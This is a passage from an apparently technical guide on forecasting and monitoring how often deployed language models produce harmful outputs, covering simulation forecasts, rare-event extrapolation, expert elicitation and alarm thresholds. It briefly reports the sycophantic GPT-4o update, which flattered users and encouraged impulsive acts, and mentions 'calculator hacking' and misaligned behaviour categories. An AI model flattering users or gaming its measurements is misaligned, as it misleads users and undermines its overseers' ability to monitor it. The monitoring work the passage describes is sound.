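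The forecasts were also too low on average. Of the 20 for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was exact. The geometric mean of the ratio of actual to forecast rates was 1.5, or 1.3 without calculator hacking. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, the average ratio was about 1.3 for GPT-5.1, 1.4 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4. Underestimating on average for three releases in a row suggests a real bias, so an operator using that version of the simulation should have multiplied its forecasts by about 1.3. This correction may no longer apply if the simulation changes.

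A normal curve also gives very large errors too little probability. The table compares the two normal priors with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. The t distribution has three degrees of freedom, a number chosen by judgement. Its centre and width come from a fit to all 20 errors, so it corrects for bias.

| Distribution of the log error | 95% limit, as a multiple of the forecast | 99% limit | Chance of a miss like calculator hacking |
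|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.56 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1 in 40 million |
| Normal, σ = 0.87 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.7 | 10.5 | 1 in 200 |

The t distribution gives a slightly lower 95 percent limit than the wide normal curve but a higher 99 percent limit. It is the most sensible of the three for a first threshold because one of the 20 forecasts missed by a factor of 21. Twenty forecasts are too few to show how often such a miss will recur.

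Rarer harms need a wider prior, because the simulation finds few examples of them. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The forecast for extremism in GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, which would mean two events if the simulation used 200,000 conversations. If chance were the only source of error, the 95 percent upper limit would then be 2.8 per 100,000, below the actual rate of 4.6. One way to allow for small counts is to add 1/x to the variance of the log error, where x is the number of events behind the forecast. For two events, this raises the narrower prior's multiplier from 2.5 to 4.4. The result is a little too cautious, because the past errors already include some of the noise from small counts.

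### Forecasts published since June 2026

OpenAI has started to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, forecasts about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. It also predicts that, compared with GPT-5.5, sexual content will rise by 40 percent, to about 70 per 100,000 turns, and bad replies about mental health will fall by about 40 percent, to about 20 per 100,000.

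When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories and mostly consistent with chance. This suggests the newer simulation is more faithful. But the test leaves out any change in traffic after release, so 1.2 is a lower bound on the typical forecast error.

The predicted changes compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so faults common to both cancel out. An operator could forecast the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. The earlier data offer limited support for this method. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, it would have reduced the RMS log error from 0.53 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.83 to 0.79 for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.1, it would have raised the error from 0.43 to 0.88, mainly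 because GPT-5's extremism rate was close to zero. Actual rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would still have been about 1.3 to 1.4 times the forecasts on average.

Nobody has yet been able to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts. OpenAI says it changed the simulation so much after publishing them that comparing them with real rates would be unfair. GPT-5.4's measured harassment rate was also seven times the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 63.4 per 100,000, though changes to policies and graders may account for part of the difference. A developer that improves its simulation should therefore rerun the new version on earlier releases whose real rates it knows. Otherwise, it has no record of errors from which to build a prior.

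OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator could centre its prior for similar coding work on half of Sol's rate, but the result is weak evidence about conversations with the public. For disallowed content, the card gives scores on difficult prompts, not rates in ordinary use.

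Coding tasks are hard to replay because the model may run commands and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

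### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators and companies with no earlier model have no private conversations to replay, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

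In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecasts and the real rates. About 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the log errors were roughly normal, σ would be 1.2 and the upper limit would be 7.5 times the forecast. The prior would then be worth less than one event, which is still better than having no estimate of the rate.

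Six categories of behaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. Sheahan and Carroll also hid the model's private reasoning from the grader, since outsiders usually can't see it. The average error for misaligned behaviour grew only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to set a first threshold for ordinary chat harms, but should not rely on it for a coding assistant.

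### Forecasting the riskiest query

Some harms are too rare to appear in a simulation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces the harmful output, even when no sampled reply does. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the highest probability for any query in a much larger deployment.

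The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

A least-squares fit to the ten highest test scores gives a and b. The riskiest of n queries corresponds to a share of 1/n, so its forecast score and probability are

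ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

This is the Gumbel-tail method, named after the distribution that such maxima tend to follow. The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has the wrong sign for b, as the line before it in their paper shows. In practice, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 100 chance. As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −3 and −2, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives −1.33 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, or a chance of 4.6 percent, and the next step gives 13 percent for the riskiest of 100,000.

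Jones and colleagues tested this method on queries that a model had written to extract dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. For an operator worried about harm, a forecast that is too low is the worse error because it makes the model seem safer than it is.

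The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which can be so small that even a large relative error makes no practical difference. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5.

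The highest probability of a harmful reply to any one query doesn't determine the overall rate of harmful replies. If one query in 100,000 has a 13 percent chance of a harmful reply and the rest have none, the expected rate is 0.13 per 100,000 turns. If every query has a 0.1 percent chance, the expected rate is 100 per 100,000 turns, although the highest probability is much lower. A forecast of the highest probability could help developers decide whether to release a model or block a type of request, but they can't use it to set an alarm threshold for a weekly count.

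Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among n queries, which does imply a rate. For a rare harm, a 20 percent chance in 100,000 queries implies about 0.22 harmful outputs per 100,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, a factor of about 20. A prior that wide would count for less than a tenth of an observed event. It would also describe only traffic like the test queries, because the study assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same source. An operator would have to multiply the rate by the share of real messages that resemble the test queries, and attackers may change their wording once a model is public.

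### Estimating one query's risk with fewer samples

Measuring p for a single query can be expensive. If the chance of a harmful reply is one in 10,000, then 500 ordinary replies will contain none 95 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, in which the replies come from a substitute model that produces harmful ones more often. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

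estimated risk = (1/k) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the original model / probability under the substitute).

Here k is the total number of replies, harmful or not. Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the substitute are harmful, and each harmful reply was 5,000 times as likely under the substitute as under the original. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average for any substitute that can produce every reply the original can. But if the original has a kind of harmful reply that the substitute seldom writes, most samples will miss it and give an estimate that is too low.

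Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. They checked against 10,000 ordinary replies per query and left out queries where none of those was harmful, so the check can't confirm their lowest estimates, some of which are around five in a trillion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to study outputs estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues apply it needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model from its developer usually can't use this method.

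To extend the prediction from one query to many, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used 30 percent of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but almost every request had rewordings in both groups, so the test shows that the method works on new wordings but not whether it works on new subjects.

An operator could estimate the rate by averaging the estimated risk of each message in a random sample of traffic. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 messages are risky and each has a 10 percent chance of a harmful reply, giving a rate of 5 per 100,000. A simulation with one reply to each of 100,000 messages has a standard error of about 2.2. If the operator knew each message's risk exactly, the standard error would fall to about 0.7, the same as simulating one reply to each of a million messages. This gain nearly disappears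 if the risky messages almost always produce harm, because one reply to a message then gives almost as much information about its risk as many replies would. More precise sampling does not reduce errors from an unfaithful simulation or changing traffic, so the operator should still widen the prior to account for the errors of past forecasts.

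## Priors from expert judgement

Some operators have neither an earlier record to borrow nor suitable traffic to replay. A company might launch an assistant that makes payments from users' bank accounts, or someone might think of a harm that nobody has counted before. The operator then has to use what statisticians call expert elicitation, which means asking people who know the system how often they expect the harm to occur and turning their answers into a prior.

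Experts can also judge how far an old record applies to a new model. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials. In one, an expert ranked earlier studies by relevance to the new trial. An AI operator could similarly ask experts to help choose the prior on τ.

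### Asking a question that data could answer

Experts' estimates are comparable only if the experts are all estimating the same quantity. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts knew only the hardest task the model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They also wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers discarded two people's answers because those people had misread the question. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75 to 30 percent after the group discussed it.

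The operator could ask experts, "Of the first million turns we grade after launch, how many will our reviewers label harmful under this definition?" A million turns is better than one week's 100,000 because chance has proportionally less effect on the count. An expert who was certain the rate was 5 per 100,000 would still have to allow for a weekly count of 9, which the operator could mistake for doubt about the rate. A count may also be easier to judge than a probability of 0.005 percent. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the organisers of a forecasting tournament, people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, or to exaggerate them when asked about them.

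Every expert should then receive the same evidence, such as test results, rates of related harms and a description of the expected users. Some researchers worry that experts will treat the exercise as a test and repeat the figures they were given. Morgan and colleagues still consider training essential, though only 22 of the 41 publications reported any. A practice question on a harm whose rate the operator already knows would show whether an expert has understood the task.

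Each expert next gives a range and a central estimate in private, so that nobody starts from a colleague's number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites evidence that people asked for a central value tend to give the single most likely one. If the median is 5 and the 95th percentile is 20, the most likely value may be 2.5. An operator that wants the median should therefore ask for a number that the rate is equally likely to be above or below.

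The experts then see each other's figures and reasons, discuss the differences, and revise their answers in private. The discussion should bring out misreadings and evidence that only one person knew about. An expert who is not persuaded can keep their original answer.

### Fitting a curve and checking what it implies

Suppose an expert settles on a median of 5 per 100,000 turns and a 95th percentile of 20. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a normal curve, suits a quantity that cannot be negative and may be much higher than expected. Its spread on the log scale is

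σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645 = ln(20/5) / 1.645 ≈ 0.84.

If the expert raises the 95th percentile to 50 and keeps the median the same, σ becomes 1.40. The table shows what each answer implies for the standard case of 100,000 graded turns a week.

| | 95th percentile of 20 | 95th percentile of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate per 100,000 | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| Chance that the rate is above the tolerance limit of 10 | 21% | 31% |
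| Chance of no harmful outputs in the first week | 6% | 12% |
| Chance of 11 or more in the first week | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of more than 50 in the first week | 0.3% | 5% |

A log-normal curve widens equally in both directions on the log scale, so the wider prior makes both a clean first week and a terrible one more likely. Its 5th percentile falls from 1.25 to 0.5. An expert who only wanted to allow for a worse outcome may not have intended this, so the operator should also ask for a low percentile and, if necessary, fit a different spread on each side of the median. The narrower prior has an effective sample size of only about 1.4 events, and the wider one about half an event.

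More than one curve can fit the same two percentiles. Like the log-normal, Gamma(1.1, 0.16) has a median of about 5 and a 95th percentile of about 20, and the operator could update it by simple addition. But it gives an 11 percent chance of a clean first week, twice the log-normal's figure. To choose between them, the operator can ask the expert whether the chance of a clean first week is closer to one in nine or one in 18. Only one of the publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed compared several fitted curves, and many seem to have kept a poorly fitting one because it was mathematically convenient.

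Experts may find it easier to judge two parts of a rate separately, the share of messages that are at risk and the share of those that get a harmful reply. Multiplying the two medians gives the median rate. If the parts are independent, multiplying their 95th percentiles overstates the 95th percentile of the rate, because it assumes that both parts are high together. For example, if each part has a 95th percentile 2.7 times its median, the product is more than seven times the median rate, but the correct figure is about four times.

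### SHELF, Cooke's method and IDEA

Over half of the publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed used some version of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of templates and software for running an elicitation meeting. Experts first make their judgements alone. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which they agree on the one distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after listening to them. This gives the operator a single prior and the reasons for it, but a confident speaker can dominate the meeting, and some groups never agree.

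Discussion can also increase agreement within a group without making its estimates more accurate. Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups and gave both the same evidence. For the second-hardest task, the three people who answered in one group began at 40, 55 and 60 percent and ended at 55 to 60. In the other group, two people began at 32 and 35 percent and both ended at 33. The first group was impressed by the model's technical skill, while the second thought that isolated exercises were weak evidence about real malware. An operator that had held only one of these meetings would have seen close agreement and missed the dispute between the groups.

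Cooke's classical method combines experts' judgements mathematically instead of asking the experts to reach a consensus. Experts answer test questions whose true answers the organisers know, giving ranges as well as central estimates. An expert gets more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth as often as they should. The prior is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

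The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. Trial designers struggle to find test questions close enough to their subject. An AI operator can find closer ones by asking experts to estimate the rates of harmful outputs from earlier models, provided the experts have not already seen those rates. But a short test is a noisy measure of skill. If one expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time and an overconfident expert's contain it only 70 percent of the time, the overconfident expert will capture the truth at least as often on ten independent questions about one time in five.

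The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) has two rounds of private estimates with a discussion between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the range contains the true value. The confidence percentage can change the prior a great deal. If an expert gives a range of 2 to 15 per 100,000 with 80 percent confidence, a log-normal curve with equal tails outside the range has a 95th percentile of about 20 per 100,000. With 60 percent confidence in the same range, the 95th percentile rises to about 39.

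IDEA is probably the best starting point for an AI operator, because experts can do it remotely and it keeps their disagreements visible. The operator can add a few of Cooke's test questions to check whether the experts' ranges are generally too narrow, which takes less evidence than ranking individual experts. Morgan and colleagues cite a recommended panel size of four to ten experts.

### Combining two experts who disagree

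Suppose one expert's median is 1 per 100,000 and another's is 50 per 100,000, each with a spread of 0.84. The operator can use linear pooling, which averages the probabilities the two experts give to each possible rate. Another option is logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of their probability densities, exponentiates the average, and rescales the result so that it adds up to one.

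| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.34 to 147 | 1.8 to 28 |
| Chance that the rate is between 3.5 and 14 | 7% | 59% |
| Chance that the rate is above 10 | 49% | 34% |
| Chance that the rate is above 50 | 25% | 1% |

Averaging logarithms makes a rate near 7 the most likely result, even though both experts considered it improbable. It also nearly eliminates rates above 50, which one of them thought as likely as not. Morgan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer linear pooling when experts' distributions hardly overlap. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves, producing a curve with two humps that accurately shows the disagreement.

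Real data can settle such a dispute quickly. If the first week brought three harmful outputs, the weight on the view of the expert who gave the lower estimate would rise from 50 to about 98 percent. Logarithmic pooling would already have merged the experts' views into one, so the operator could not use the data to choose between them. It makes more sense when the experts roughly agree and differ only through small errors of judgement.

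Linear pooling still hides disagreement among experts if the operator keeps only the average. *Incorporating External Information in Analyses of Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes a migraine trial in which 11 experts each distributed 100 "virtual patients" among 12 ranges of possible benefit. On average they gave a 20 percent chance that adding the new treatment would make results worse, but individual answers ranged from 5 to 50 percent. The operator should keep the individual answers and check whether using only the most pessimistic one would change the alert threshold.

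### Overconfidence and forecasting records

Experts' ranges are often too narrow. Psychologists have reduced the problem modestly by asking separately for the low end, which the truth has a 90 percent chance of exceeding, and the high end, which it has a 90 percent chance of falling below. Regular feedback may help more. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percent.

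An operator that has measured its experts' overconfidence can correct for it. Suppose the experts' 90 percent ranges for earlier models contained the true rate only 70 percent of the time, with no tendency to be too high or too low. The operator should then make the spread of their log rates about 1.6 times as wide. For a median of 5, that moves the 95th percentile from 20 to 45, nearly the same change as in the worked example.

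Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and the rest "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding forecasting records. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI results, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. These four misses are not independent, since faster overall progress than expected would explain them all. The same forecasters were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and carbon capture, so their errors did not all come from a general reluctance to predict change.

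Experts have made similar errors about AI capabilities in later surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems, although later sets may be harder. Such results are a reason to allow for surprises when a model gains new abilities, but they don't measure how well experts predict rates of misbehaviour, which can fall as models improve.

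The 2022 tournament also offers some evidence that operators gain much more from combining forecasts than from choosing the right group of forecasters. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, so experts estimating a rate for a new model should start from any rate the operator already has and explain why theirs differs.

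Weighting experts by past performance is more promising when they have long records. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the Good Judgment Project gave more influence to proven forecasters in a tournament whose questions resolved within weeks or months. Morgan and colleagues report that in clinical trials, equal weights tend to produce well-calibrated but wide priors, while unequal weights can produce narrower ones. A narrower prior is an advantage only if the weights reflect skill, and an operator launching its first product has little evidence of that. Such an operator should start with equal weights and reconsider after several releases, when it can compare each expert's earlier ranges with the measured rates.

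Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. A panel on a new AI harm could reasonably include one or two experienced forecasters alongside people who know the model and the harm.

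### Elicitation studies on AI risk

Researchers have used these methods mostly for catastrophic misuse. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts did not expect models to match such a team until after 2030, but later tests found that they already had, so part of the condition for the higher estimate was already met.

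Nobody can check soon whether 0.3 or 1.5 percent was right, because under either estimate most years will have no such epidemic. An expert's prior for harmful outputs is much easier to check, because at a rate of 5 per 100,000, a month of grading in the standard case yields about 20 events.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports an IDEA study of ransomware attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, for a single type of attack. The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over probabilities. A rate of harmful outputs resembles those quantities because it effectively has no upper limit, so an operator should expect experts to disagree widely about it.

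The study also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with nearly everyone as when they agreed. They may have been right, but a facilitator should at least ask them what they know that the others don't. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

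Consulting experts takes time and money, so some researchers have asked language models to play the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls recent work promising because the models' estimates correlate highly with human ones. But highly correlated estimates can still all be too low. In the ransomware study, the probabilities given by five simulated experts were on average within 6 percent of the human estimates, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did, which is unsurprising because all five were the same model with different instructions. An operator could use a model to find gaps in the evidence file, but should not count its simulated experts as independent opinions.

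### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh informal expert judgement against measurements when deciding whether to launch an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people with long experience of model behaviour tried the update, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

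The update reached all users by 25 April. It made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

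OpenAI concluded that launching had been a mistake and that the testers had noticed a problem that its measurements had missed. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The user trial could even have hidden the problem, since people may approve of a reply because it flatters them. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative warnings, even when other measures look good.

The case shows that experts can notice a problem nobody has written a test for, but it is much weaker evidence that they can estimate how often a problem occurs. The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so the case gives no false-alarm rate for such warnings. A commentary in the newsletter Interconnects is sympathetic to OpenAI's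 dilemma, noting that odd-seeming models are common in development and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

Sycophancy was also common enough for a person to notice in ordinary conversation. A tester who reads 1,000 replies probably won't see a harm that occurs 5 times in 100,000 turns, so experts judging rare harms have to reason from what they know about the model and its users.

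When a tester raises a vague doubt, the operator should ask the tester to describe the behaviour, write a definition from the description, and grade the old and new versions against it. If there is no time for that before launch, the operator can still adjust the prior to reflect the doubt. The operator might leave the median at 5, move the 95th percentile from 20 to 50, and record the tester's reason beside the new figure.

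## Turning a distribution into an alarm threshold

A prior, whether it comes from earlier models, a simulation or a panel of experts, is a distribution over possible rates. The people who review the weekly count need a single number at which to start an investigation. Two main rules are used to get that number, and they can give thresholds that differ by a factor of three from the same prior.

### The predictive rule and the posterior rule

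One example is the standard case with a Gamma(20, 4) prior, which carries as much information as 20 harmful outputs in 400,000 turns. Its mean is the normal rate of 5 per 100,000 turns.

Under the predictive rule, the operator investigates when the count would be unusual for a normal week. It chooses a small probability, here 5 percent, and sets the alarm threshold at the smallest count c for which

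P(X ≥ c) ≤ 0.05,

where X is next week's count under the predictive distribution. With this prior, X has a mean of 5 and a variance of 6.25. The chance of 9 or more harmful outputs is 9.0 percent and the chance of 10 or more is 4.9 percent, so the threshold is 10. In other words, the operator investigates any count above the 95th percentile, which is 9.

Under the posterior rule, the operator investigates when the rate probably exceeds the tolerance limit L. After x harmful outputs in t units of exposure, it raises the alarm if

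P(λ > L | x) > k,

where k is a cut-off such as 50 percent. For a gamma prior with a whole number a, this probability equals the chance that a Poisson count with mean (b + t)L is at most a + x − 1, which a spreadsheet can calculate. Here the Poisson mean is 5 × 10 = 50. The probability that the rate is above 10 is 48 percent after a count of 30 and 54 percent after a count of 31, so a 50 percent cut-off gives a threshold of 31.

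The thresholds are so far apart because the predictive rule tests whether the count is surprising, not whether the rate is too high. Suppose a week brings 12 harmful outputs. A count that high had only a 1.3 percent chance, so something may have changed, and the predictive rule triggers an investigation. But the posterior mean is only 6.4, and the probability that the rate is above 10 is 0.3 percent, so the rate is very probably still tolerable.

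The posterior rule can also raise an alarm when the predictive rule does not. An operator whose earlier records show 48 harmful outputs in 400,000 turns would expect 12 a week. If the next week had 12, the predictive rule would not raise an alarm, because that count is normal. The posterior rule would, because the probability that the rate is above 10 would be 91 percent.

The posterior rule works poorly if the operator applies it to one week at a time. At a true rate of 15, the count reaches the threshold of 31 in only about one week in 5,000, whereas the predictive rule detects the same rise in 93 percent of weeks. The posterior rule's threshold is so high partly because Gamma(20, 4) gives a rate above 10 only a one in 5,700 chance before the week begins. The calculation also assumes that old and new turns share a single rate, which is false if an update has just broken something. If the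 count stayed at 15 a week and the operator kept adding it to the record, the posterior mean would take four weeks to reach 10. A prior that allows for sudden changes would lower the threshold.

With a prior like this one, it makes more sense to use the predictive rule to start investigations and the posterior rule to decide on disruptive responses, such as withdrawing the model. A reason to suspect a change is enough to justify an investigation, but withdrawing a model that millions of people use requires good evidence that its rate of harmful outputs is unacceptable.

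A very low count can also deserve attention. Under the same predictive distribution, a week with no harmful outputs has a 1.2 percent chance of occurring. The model may have improved, or the grader may have stopped working. Testing the grader on known harmful outputs would take an hour and show whether it still works.

### Setting the cut-off from costs

A 50 percent cut-off is right only if a missed event and a false alarm are equally costly. Let p be the posterior probability that the rate is above the tolerance limit, C_false the cost of an unnecessary investigation, and C_miss the cost of leaving an excessive rate alone until the next count. If the operator investigates, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Investigating is cheaper when

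p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/10. This lowers the alarm threshold in the standard case from 31 to 22.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cut-off | Investigate at a count of | Missed event in a week at rate 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31 | 99.98% |
| 9 | 10% | 22 | 95% |
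| 99 | 1% | 15 | 47% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 11 | 12% |

A miss would have to be about 1,100 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the threshold down to 10, where the predictive rule puts it. That ratio is plausible for some harms, but in this example it mostly compensates for a prior that nearly rules out high rates. If the operator believes that sudden rises are more common than the prior implies, it should change the prior rather than invent a ratio it couldn't defend.

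The cost of missing a rise in harmful outputs depends on all the operator's traffic, not just the graded sample. Suppose the system produces 10 million turns a week and the operator grades 100,000 of them. A rise from 5 to 15 harmful outputs in the sample then means 1,000 more a week across all traffic. If the operator would pay $45 to prevent each one, a missed week costs $45,000. If an investigation takes $5,000 of staff time, the ratio of the two costs is nine. A company with ten times the traffic and the same sample size would have a ratio of 90 and a threshold of 16. Larger operators should therefore investigate at lower counts, unless their investigations cost proportionally more.

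The formula treats every rate above 10 as equally bad, although a rate of 40 does far more damage than a rate of 11. An operator can fix this by averaging the loss from a miss over the whole posterior. The formula also counts every investigation at a rate of 10 or below as a waste, even if it finds the cause of a smaller rise.

### Statistical tolerance intervals

In statistics, a tolerance interval is a range that contains, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of future observations. "Tolerance" here does not refer to what anyone is willing to accept. Drug manufacturers use these intervals to show that properties such as a product's strength stay consistent between batches.

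Chen and van der Vaart (2022), in *Bayesian tolerance regions, with an application to linear mixed models*, distinguish two versions of a tolerance interval. The first covers the stated share on average over uncertainty about the process. It is a Bayesian predictive interval, so it already gives the threshold of 10. The second covers the stated share with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent, and they report that the drug industry seems to prefer it. The upper end of this second interval is an upper confidence bound on one percentile of the population (*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, 2026).

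In the standard case, an operator can find a limit that covers 95 percent of normal weeks with 95 percent confidence in two steps.

1. Take the 95th percentile of the prior for the normal rate. For Gamma(20, 4), it is 6.97 per 100,000 turns.
2. Take the 95th percentile of a Poisson count at that rate, which is 12.

The operator would then investigate at a weekly count of 13 instead of 10. At the normal rate of 5, false alarms would fall from 3.2 to 0.2 percent of weeks, but if the rate rose to 15, the operator would miss the increase in 27 percent of weeks instead of 7. The extra confidence protects against the possibility that the normal rate is higher than 5. That suits a manufacturer that has to guarantee a product's consistency, but an operator that mainly fears missing a rise gains little from it.

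Both calculations assume Poisson counts, but real counts may clump. An operator with a long record could avoid that assumption by using the highest weekly count on record as the limit. For this limit to cover 95 percent of weeks with 95 percent confidence, the chance that every recorded week fell below the true 95th percentile must be at most 5 percent. With n recorded weeks that chance is 0.95^n, so the operator needs at least 59 weeks. Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó (2025), in *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes*, give the same formula and suggest one more observation for a Bayesian method that uses almost no prior information. With 100 weeks, the limit is the second-highest count. Few models stay in service unchanged for 59 weeks, so most operators will have to assume some distribution.

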